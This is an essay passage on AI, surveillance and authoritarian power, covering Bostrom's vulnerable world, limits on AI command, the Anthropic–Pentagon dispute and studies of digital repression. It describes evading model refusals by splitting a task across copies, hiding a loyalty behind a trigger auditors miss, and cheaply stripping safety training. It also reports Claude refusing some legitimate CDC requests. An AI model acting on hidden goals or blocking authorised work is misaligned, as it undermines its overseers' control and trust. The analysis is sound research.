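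In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what happens when everyone can get a dangerous technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

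Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Governments could have closed every physics department, but somebody would still have worked out the secret or leaked it. After the first cities burned, the authorities might have confiscated glass, raided homes, paid informants and executed people on the spot for owning banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, and in the pessimistic one law and order break down completely.

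The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
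- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade. He doesn't say whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

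Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and surveillance is not the main remedy for all of them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Policing that stops attacks in advance |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to cause it | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Effective global governance |
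| 2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Effective global governance, sometimes with stricter policing |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that nobody recognises | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody else rushes ahead |

He argues that gentler remedies for Type 1 are inadequate. Censorship can delay a discovery, but others will make it again. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would help less than one might expect. Suppose there are a million such people, and the number needed to devastate the world with a new weapon could be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving their number would prevent disaster only if the weapon needed more than 500,000 of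 them, which has a probability of about 5%.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom then imagines a system that could stop almost any attack. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously sends out encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the recording. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send police or a drone. People can take off their tags only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

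This system's software monitors everyone all the time, whereas Bentham's prison relied on inmates not knowing when they were being watched. Encrypted messages would not help the wearer much, since the cameras could record his screen as he typed.

Bostrom estimates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. For the 2019 population of 7.7 billion, that is about $1.1 trillion a year, which was below 1% of world output after adjusting for price differences between countries and slightly above 1% at market exchange rates. The $140 is more than 500 times the 26 cents per person that it might cost to have a small language model read people's messages, but Bostrom thinks the system could still pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

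He concedes that such a system could help despots protect themselves from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If the wrong people captured a world government, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a system that governments built for emergencies and left switched off would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler could turn it on.

But Bostrom also thinks it could be too late to start building the surveillance system once a black ball appeared. A blogger might explain how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, leaving hours or days to respond, while the system would take years to build. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use and letting each see only the information it needs. He adds that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a more dangerous project during a crisis.

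Bostrom presents this as only one consideration in favour of the panopticon, and mostly leaves out the reasons against it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, also interprets his argument as only a partial reason for the panopticon. The economist Robin Hanson still objects to the imbalance, arguing in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone who looks for new advantages of stronger government should look equally hard for new disadvantages.

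### How openness could lead to surveillance

Howard and Wenger think keeping AI out of public hands would require a surveillance state. Bostrom's argument suggests that releasing AI could also lead to one, if AI made mass destruction easy.

Suppose one person in a million would use a certain weapon if they could make it. If only 1,000 specialists have the necessary tools, the chance that any of them would use it is about 0.1%, and their employers can reduce it further by vetting them. If a million people have the tools, the chance rises to 63%, and with 10 million it is over 99.99%. Vetting specialists would then no longer be enough, and the government would have to watch a large part of the population.

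Voters might also demand surveillance, in which case a dictator would not have to force it on them. Bostrom expects that after terrorists destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

Samuel Hammond thinks much smaller dangers could have a similar effect. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he asks readers to imagine that everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could give up on privacy and change their customs, put lead in their walls and underwear, or ban the glasses and create an agency with the power to inspect everyone's eyewear. A voluntary agreement not to use them would fail, because each person would gain by breaking it whatever the others did.

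Hammond thinks AI resembles these glasses, since it can already use Wi-Fi signals to locate people in a room. If such abilities spread faster than people can adapt, he fears that governments will either build an "AI Leviathan" or become too weak to protect anyone. The AI Leviathan, named after the all-powerful state in Thomas Hobbes's book, would keep order through constant surveillance. Where governments became too weak, private organisations would provide security to those who accepted their rules.

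Hammond's main historical example is the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, when 19 terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people. The American government tightened airport security and expanded surveillance through the Patriot Act. Hammond thinks it overreacted. Fear of flying may have caused about 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. Many of the measures stayed in place after the fear subsided, and officials found new uses for them.

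The example suggests that governments may expand surveillance long before anything threatens civilisation. But it also shows that a democracy can undo some of that expansion. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. If attacks on the scale of 2001 had continued every year, that vote would have been much harder to win.

Hammond warns against releasing potentially dangerous AI models before defences exist. Buterin similarly wants defensive technology to come first. Hammond does not want to stop AI, however, and he values open-source models as a check on governments and large companies.

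### Would the cure be worse?

A worldwide surveillance system might prevent a catastrophe but create the conditions for permanent dictatorship. Bostrom says the system should suppress only what a very large majority strongly condemns, such as building a weapon of mass destruction. But a new government could also use cameras meant for detecting bombs to find banned books.

This problem gets worse over time. If no defence against a black ball is possible, the world stays vulnerable for as long as people remember how to make it, and the surveillance has to last just as long. If there were a 0.5% chance each year that someone would capture the system and use it to rule permanently, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 39%. Splitting control among independent parties could reduce the yearly risk, but they would have to stay independent for generations.

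The case for the panopticon also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover, whereas it could not recover from a truly permanent dictatorship. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future might therefore accept the panopticon to prevent extinction, but not to prevent a plague that killed 15% of the population. The case is strongest when the danger is extremely destructive and cannot be prevented in any other way.

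### Defence and narrower controls

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another essay critical of Bostrom, points out that few people may want to cause a global catastrophe. That would reduce the danger from weapons that take many people or great skill to use, but it would be less reassuring about a weapon that one person could use to kill billions. The essay also questions whether technology has to keep developing. Bostrom agrees that stopping a few especially dangerous kinds of research could make sense, but thinks stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and disastrous in itself.

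Defences may also improve as quickly as weapons. Masnick expects openness to help, because the more people can examine a program, the sooner someone fixes its flaws. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions after the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei doubts that defenders will always benefit more than attackers, and is most worried about biology. Capable models might quickly help people turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. Scientists published the Covid virus's genome in January 2020 and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December, but making and distributing enough doses for the world took much longer.

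Some measures could make such attacks harder without watching everyone. Bostrom himself suggests letting a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of allowing anyone to buy a DNA synthesis machine. Someone who used an AI model to design a dangerous virus would then still have to order its genetic material. The company could compare the order with known pathogens and check the customer's identity before making the DNA. Governments could also run background checks on staff in certain laboratories, require licences for amateur biologists, and fund better disease monitoring and air filters.

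These controls would affect relatively few people, and a government could not easily use them against its political opponents, because a list of people who order DNA would be little help in finding protest organisers. The controls would also work whether an attacker got his design from an open model, a closed one or a textbook, so they are a useful backup if a dangerous model has already spread.

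Bostrom warns that narrower controls, such as monitoring companies that make DNA, cover only some dangers and might work only for a while. If people learned to make a virus from ingredients found in any kitchen, monitoring these companies would not prevent it, just as guarding uranium would not prevent people from making nuclear bombs if the bombs needed only glass, metal and a battery. But nobody has shown that a virus can be made this way. Until someone does, narrower controls can reduce the danger from biotechnology, the technology most likely to produce an invention that destroys civilization, without building the surveillance system that a future dictator would want.

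## The case for limits on those who command AI systems

Export controls, licences and the open publication of models affect who gets a dangerous technology, but they do not limit what a president can do with AI that his government already has. A country could have open models, a free press and a long lead over its rivals and still lose its democracy if one person could direct its military and police systems without anyone else's consent. Some writers therefore want to limit what anyone, including an elected leader, can make AI systems do on his own authority.

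Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who described how AI could let plotters stage a coup without helpers, take this approach. They want the machines and the rules for using them to provide the restraint that soldiers and officials provide now. Developers would train models not to assist with coups and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that nobody commanded enough of it to seize power alone.

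### Refusals, audits and shared keys

A developer can teach a model to refuse unlawful orders by including such orders in its training and rewarding refusals. Testers then try to trick the model into obeying. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should refuse to break certain basic laws even when their owners tell them to, especially if the owner is a government.

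An official could get around this by dividing the work. He could ask one copy of a model to list everyone who attended a rally, a second to find their addresses, and a third to plan routes for forty police vans. Each request looks like ordinary police work. Someone outside the chain of command would have to see the records of all three requests to catch this.

A model may also refuse when it shouldn't. In 2025 a commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control, the American public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In a constitutional crisis, people may also disagree about which orders are lawful. If a president says an emergency decree allows mass arrests and the courts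 have not yet ruled, the model needs a rule for whose reading of the law to follow.

A model's refusals offer little protection if it secretly serves somebody. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. An army that rents a model over the internet has the same limited access as the fourth team.

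A skilled saboteur would hide a loyalty more carefully than these researchers did, perhaps behind a trigger that no auditor would guess. Auditors would also want a record of who changed the model and what data they used. Before installing the model, the army could compute a digital fingerprint of the file and compare it with the fingerprint of the version that passed the audit. The two would differ if anyone had altered even one parameter.

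Authority over an AI system can be shared among several people. For example, a drone fleet could be built to reject any order to operate inside the country unless three of five officials had signed it with their own cryptographic keys. Suppose each official has a 20% chance of going along with an unlawful order. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three will sign is about 6%, compared with 20% for a single commander. Lawful orders could still be approved when some officials are absent. If each is unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least three will be available more than 99% of the time.

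The calculation fails if the president appoints all five officials, since they may all sign for the same reason. Giving some of the keys to people he cannot dismiss, such as judges or opposition legislators, would be safer. This would be too slow for shooting down a missile, but few lawful uses of armed drones against a country's own citizens are that urgent.

### Six systems already in use

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) provides some evidence on how safeguards work in practice. It compares six AI systems that governments, companies or armies had used or tried out, across ten stages of each system's life: the original idea, public justification, procurement, design, connection to other systems, testing, launch, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state.

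| System | Purpose | What the researchers report | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras, United States | Reading number plates | Police must log a reason for each search, but often enter vague ones | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Officers have wide discretion, and regulation is a patchwork of recommendations | Expanding |
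| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged applications from non-Dutch citizens more often in testing | City officials scrapped it |
| Lavender, used by Israel in Gaza | Identifying suspected militants as targets | Error rate of about 10%, with very brief human checks | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang, China | Flagging people as security threats | Combines medical, location and phone data, and targets Uyghurs | Expanding |
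| Sfera, Moscow | Paying metro fares by face recognition | Police used it to detain protesters | Expanding |

The researchers looked for features that contribute to six characteristics of authoritarian rule: greater state power to coerce people, weaker oversight, safeguards that exist only for show, monopoly or manipulation of information by the authorities, action against people before they have done anything, and exclusion of particular groups from political life or legal protection.

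Sania and colleagues found many of the same features in democracies and autocracies, including pooled databases, gaps in regulation and staff who ignored the rules. They had expected sharp differences. Some of the systems were technically crude. The Xinjiang platform used advanced cameras to collect information, but reportedly relied on simple rules to decide whom to detain. Limits that cover only the most advanced AI would therefore miss systems that already do great harm.

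The study is much weaker evidence that the type of government makes no difference. The researchers looked for features that enable repression and left those that restrain it for later work. They also recorded whether a feature was present, not how much harm it did, so a vague search log in an American town and mass detention in Xinjiang both count. The only system that officials formally dismantled was in Amsterdam, where they could cite published tests showing it performed worse than the existing method.

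Human approval can be a weak safeguard, as it appears to have been with Lavender. The Israeli military said that analysts checked whether each target met legal criteria, but investigative reporters found that they spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly confirming that the target was male. An official who holds one of five keys would likewise be a poor safeguard if he had no time to read the order or would lose his job for refusing.

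### Limits on data and face recognition

Moscow introduced Sfera as a more convenient way to pay for the metro. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and some former protesters say officers arrested them before public holidays, when no protest had begun. In a country with independent courts, a law against using fare data for policing might have prevented this.

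Such laws can limit what the state collects, how long it keeps the data and which agencies can see it. Suppose a city's cameras record a million number plates a day. If the law requires the city to delete them after three days, a new mayor who wants to trace his opponents' movements has 3 million records to search. If the city keeps them for five years, he has about 1.8 billion. A legislature can also require a warrant for each person the police want to follow, which adds little work to a murder investigation but makes it impractical to follow a million people.

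These laws often exempt the agencies that most need limits. The European Union's AI Act heavily restricts live face recognition by police in public places, but does not apply to national security. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement and intelligence work. American agencies have avoided some warrant requirements by buying people's location records from data brokers. Sania and colleagues report that informal arrangements with private owners of Flock cameras have helped US federal agents get around state restrictions.

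### Privacy by design, and what it costs

Engineers can also build systems that never give the state a usable record of each person. One method is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no individual's data has much effect on the result. Formally, a procedure M has ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of possible results R,

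P(M(D) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ R)

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that person.

Suppose a statistics office asks people whether they attended a protest. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who attended says "yes" 75% of the time and someone who didn't says it 25% of the time, a ratio of 3, so ε is about 1.1. If 10% of a million people attended, about 30% will say "yes", and the office can estimate the true figure to within about 0.2 percentage points. But the answers barely help the police identify organisers. Suppose instead that one person in 10,000 is an organiser, and that every organiser attended and nobody else did. Someone who says "yes" then has only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of being an organiser.

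This method makes results less accurate, especially for small groups. In a village of 100 people, the same survey would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Training a large AI model this way also makes it less accurate, and Barez and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to keep that loss below 3% for models with billions of parameters. They add that the guarantee is hard to explain to non-experts and cannot stop a government from forcing people to install cameras.

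In federated learning, the data stays where people produced it. Hospitals building a shared diagnostic model, for example, each train a copy on their own patients' records and send only the changes in its parameters to a central server, which combines them. The health ministry never holds a national file of patients that the police could demand.

But those parameter changes can still reveal something about the patients, so the hospitals may need to add noise to them. A malicious participant can also send false changes to corrupt the model. This is hard to detect because an honest hospital with unusual patients will also send unusual changes, and much of the existing theory assumes that all participants have similar data. The method also doesn't restrict what the model is used for, so police stations could use it to train a face-recognition system together.

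Barez and colleagues identify four gaps that keep such safeguards from doing more:

- **Evidence:** Researchers have rarely measured whether organisations actually use the safeguards.
- **Capability:** Important technical problems remain unsolved, including the loss of accuracy and the corruption of federated models.
- **Deployment:** Public bodies almost never receive AI systems with the safeguards switched on by default.
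- **Asymmetry:** Authoritarian governments already have far more data and resources than citizens, so even small improvements in defence are valuable.

The researchers would also develop tools that citizens can use without permission, such as phone software that alters photographs to confuse face recognition. A dictatorship could ban these tools, and they might stop working when the police update their models. But the researchers think even a partial loss of accuracy would make repression more expensive.

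### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tested whether a supplier could impose such limits on a government. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 their contracts allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

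In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. In emails that the California court later reviewed, the company said AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

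The department held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the department could carry out. On 9 January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The immediate disagreement was therefore about who would decide how Claude could be used.

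Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused but offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company.

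### What the courts and Congress did

The department had labelled Anthropic a risk under two procurement laws, so the company challenged it in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The department first argued that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude after delivery, but later backed away from that claim.

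A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other label by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in that case doesn't require a supplier to have bad motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that the department could reasonably fear the company would design Claude to block authorised work. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

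The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies may use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, saying the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

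Neither case was about whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop it from using another company's model. By 1 May the department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho.

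Anthropic's limits were also weaker than they might have seemed from the dispute. Judge Lin found that they were purely contractual, and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. If officials had secretly broken the agreement, Anthropic might never have known. The public and Congress did learn from the dispute what kind of contract the department wanted, which they would not have learned from a quiet agreement.

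Congress could write such limits into law. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*), though it addresses weapons rather than domestic surveillance. The defence bill was still pending on 1 December. Democrats had won both houses of Congress by then, and lawmakers have promised investigations into subjects including surveillance and AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

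### Who gave the company a veto?

Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that can block a lawful military operation has a power that voters cannot take away. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. The danger grows as the military relies more on the supplier. If one company's AI ran most of the army, its chief executive could use the same veto to demand favours or help one side in a coup.

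Anthropic answered that the department makes military decisions, and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. It had stated two general limits in advance, and the department could buy from another supplier. This is a good answer while several suppliers offer similar quality, but under those conditions the company's veto doesn't restrain the government much. Limits passed by a legislature avoid both problems, because they have democratic authority and apply to every supplier.

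### Could a ruler remove the limits?

A ruler who controls parliament can repeal a surveillance law, dismiss the keyholders and order engineers to train the refusals out of a model, so these safeguards would do little for people already living under a dictatorship. In a democracy, they are meant to work before anyone has that much control. A president who needs a new law, a new model and three new keyholders has to involve more people and take longer than one who can give an order, so courts, voters and army officers have more chances to stop him.

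Those chances could be brief, as they were in Germany in 1933. But some limits keep working after a ruler repeals them. If the law has required a city to delete its number-plate records, a ruler who quickly repeals that law still cannot recover the records already deleted.

Refusals are easier to remove from open-weight models. Simon Lermen and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could undo most of the safety training in the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A security ministry could do the same without asking the developer, and a large state could train its own model without refusals. Refusals are therefore most useful in a closed system whose operator cannot retrain it alone. Where the state has the weights, protection has to come from limits outside the model, such as drones that need several keys to operate, agencies that cannot pool their databases and auditors who check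 which version is running.

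## Does surveillance keep autocrats in power?

People who fear a permanent dictatorship expect surveillance to make dictators much harder to remove, while sceptics expect it to eventually fail to keep them in power. Researchers can't test this with an experiment, so they have compared Chinese cities whose police bought different amounts of face-recognition software, dictatorships that controlled the internet to different degrees, and parts of East Germany with different numbers of informants.

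### Face recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI can reduce protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) took 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events in news reports. They also found 28,023 security contracts with makers of face-recognition software among about 3 million government purchase records. One of these contracts, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

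Police buy more of this software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, the security agencies there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of it in the next three months. The places with the most protests might therefore also have the most software, and a simple comparison could wrongly suggest that the software causes protests.

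Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. Suppose workers in two cities are angry about unpaid wages on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China. One city has clear skies and the other has a thunderstorm, so more people protest in the first. If the weather makes less difference in cities with a lot of face recognition, the software is probably stopping some people from protesting. The researchers had a program choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in the country that day.

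Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police had one standard deviation more face recognition, and about half as much effect where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software made no measurable difference, perhaps because officers could not search that much footage themselves.

The researchers found no such effect on protests from AI that hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services had bought. This is evidence against the explanation that well-run cities buy more software of every kind and also give their residents less to protest about. Differences in police hiring did not explain the result either.

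The main estimate is imprecise, since the data are consistent with a true reduction of anything from almost nothing to about half. Unlike the weather, the software purchases were not random, so police who bought the software may have adopted other methods at the same time, which the researchers could not see. Much of the unrest was also mild. The data include demands for aid and threats of a boycott as well as demonstrations, and few of these incidents would have endangered the government. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

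### What the suppliers gained

The contracts also helped the companies that won them. Two years after a company got its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of these were for commercial customers. Such companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract in a similar place came from outside the security services. Part of the reason may be that companies with access to police data can use it to improve their other products.

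Economists often expect dictatorships to fall behind in technology because inventors fear that the ruler will seize what they build. If spending on repression also pays for better technology, a regime's defences could keep improving for a long time, which permanent rule would probably require. The study shows this link between repression and innovation over only two years, though, and most of the new products were modest improvements.

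Police departments that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their recruits had desk jobs. This is some evidence that AI can reduce the labour that Pei considers essential to Chinese surveillance, though departments may still need informants even if they need fewer patrols.

### Do dictatorships that control the internet last longer?

The Communist Party ruled China throughout the years that Beraja and colleagues studied, so we cannot tell from their data whether face recognition helps a regime stay in power longer. Testing that would require a sample that includes regimes that fell.

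*How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) argues that digital tools have made dictatorships far more durable. Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had used significantly more digital repression on average than those that collapsed. The typical dictatorship ruled for about 10 years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since then.

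The increase from 10 to 25 years is weak evidence for their claim. A regime that was 25 years old in 2010 had already lasted 15 years by 2000, when digital tools began to spread. The decline in coups after the Cold War may explain much of the increase.

The same three political scientists are more cautious in their statistical work. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) combines expert ratings of six government practices into one score: monitoring, censoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and replacing popular platforms with state-controlled ones. Only monitoring is surveillance, so the score mostly measures censorship and control of access.

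A one-point rise in the score, slightly more than a standard deviation, reduced a regime's chance of facing any protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58%. The estimate compares each regime with itself at other times, so lasting differences between countries cannot explain it.

The evidence on survival is more mixed. When Frantz and colleagues compared different regimes, those with a digital repression score one point higher had a yearly failure rate about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average of 3.7%. If digital repression caused the whole difference, a one-point increase would raise a regime's median lifespan from about 18 years to about 28. But when the researchers compared each regime with itself as its score rose or fell, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The difference between regimes was also not statistically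 significant under two other standard methods.

Individual cases also vary widely. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali's regime in Tunisia had the third-highest average score, after North Korea and Turkmenistan and ahead of China, but protesters overthrew it in 2011. Singapore and Tanzania, which the dataset also counts as autocracies, scored much lower, and their ruling parties were still in power when the data ended in 2017. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks digital repression reduces the odds of a successful challenge, but lists Armenia, Sudan and The Gambia as countries where online protest movements prevailed.

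### Reverse causation

Surveillance could be linked to regime survival because stable regimes find it easier to build surveillance systems. Suppose surveillance has no effect on survival, and that there are 100 secure regimes with a 2% yearly failure rate and 100 shaky ones with a 6% rate. If 80 of the secure regimes and 20 of the shaky ones build surveillance systems, those 100 regimes will fail at 2.8% a year and the rest at 5.2%. Surveillance would then seem to cut the risk of failure almost in half.

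Comparing regimes that buy surveillance with those that don't can also understate its effect. Suppose surveillance halves the risk of failure, but 80 of the shaky regimes buy it and only 20 of the secure ones do. The buyers will fail at 2.6% a year and the rest at 2.8%, so surveillance will seem almost useless.

Both errors are plausible. Building a national internet filter takes money and years of stable government, but Chinese police also buy face recognition in response to unrest. In Cambodia, thousands of people protested against a fraudulent election in July 2013. An internet provider then temporarily blocked Facebook, officials in one province closed more than 40 internet cafés, and the government set up a "Cyber War Team" to look for opposition activity online. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. The government also used brute force, so it is hard to know how much the digital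 measures contributed to the decline.

Comparing each regime with itself does not fully solve this problem. A financial crisis might lead a ruler to censor more and also make him more likely to fall, which would hide any benefit from the censorship. The data also include only 41 collapses, so Frantz and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The expert ratings may be biased too. Experts give each year a single score, and they sharply lowered Tunisia's score for 2011 because repression eased after Ben Ali fell. The lower score could make it look as if mild repression had caused his fall. Frantz and colleagues avoid this problem by using the previous year's score. But experts who know that a regime survived may still assume that it had tight control over its opponents.

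### Arrests in place of welfare

Surveillance can change how a regime treats people even if it does not help the regime last. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) starts from the dictator's dilemma, in which frightened people hide their opinions. A ruler who can't tell which subjects would organise a protest has to keep everyone fairly content by spending on things like schools and welfare payments. If surveillance reveals the likely organisers, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

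Suppose a county has 100 potential organisers, and investigating a suspect costs 50,000 yuan. If one suspect in 20 is an organiser, finding all of them takes 2,000 investigations and costs 100 million yuan. A 60 million yuan welfare programme that kept their followers from protesting would be cheaper. If surveillance raises the share to one in five, the investigations cost 25 million yuan, and the county government can save money by cutting welfare and investigating suspects instead.

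Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that China's Ministry of Public Security began planning in 1998. It combines population records with internet monitoring and identity checks at places like hotels and railway stations. If someone on a watch list books a train to Beijing to complain about local officials, the system alerts the police in his home county, who can stop him before he leaves.

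About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase of the system by 2005, and some 280 others finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, using records from about 2,860 counties between 1994 and 2007. About 660 counties got a second phase, with networked street cameras, in stages between 2008 and 2012. Xu studied this phase by counting political prisoners, using a list of 4,531 detentions from 2006 to 2017.

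After counties got the Golden Shield, their spending on public security and their arrests of activists rose compared with other counties, while their spending on welfare and other public goods fell. The increase in security spending was probably not just the cost of the new equipment, because the central government paid most of that cost and the counties' figures do not include its share.

The counties did not get the system at random. The prefectures that finished the first phase early won ministry awards, so their police may have been unusually well funded or enthusiastic. Xu tried to allow for this by accounting for earlier repression and comparing similar counties. The measures are also imperfect, because security budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime, and the list of prisoners leaves out anyone whose arrest human rights groups did not hear about.

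Other countries show a similar pattern. Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships that increased digital repression also tended to increase torture and political killings. In Egypt, the government hacked dissidents' phones to read their files and emails, track their movements and identify their contacts. It arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

Cutting welfare could also make a regime more fragile. People who were fairly content while the state looked after them may become angry when it stops. Their anger may not matter much as long as the police keep finding the organisers. But if the surveillance fails or the police stop obeying orders, the ruler will face more discontented people and have less to offer them.

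### The Stasi

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 employees by 1989 in a country of about 16 million people. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues cite estimates of between 500,000 and 2 million informants. They also cite a ratio of one spy for every 66 citizens, which would mean about 240,000 spies, fewer than even the low estimate of informants. That ratio is still far higher than the ones they give for Saddam Hussein's Iraq (one to 5,090) and Hissène Habré's Chad (one to 10,000).

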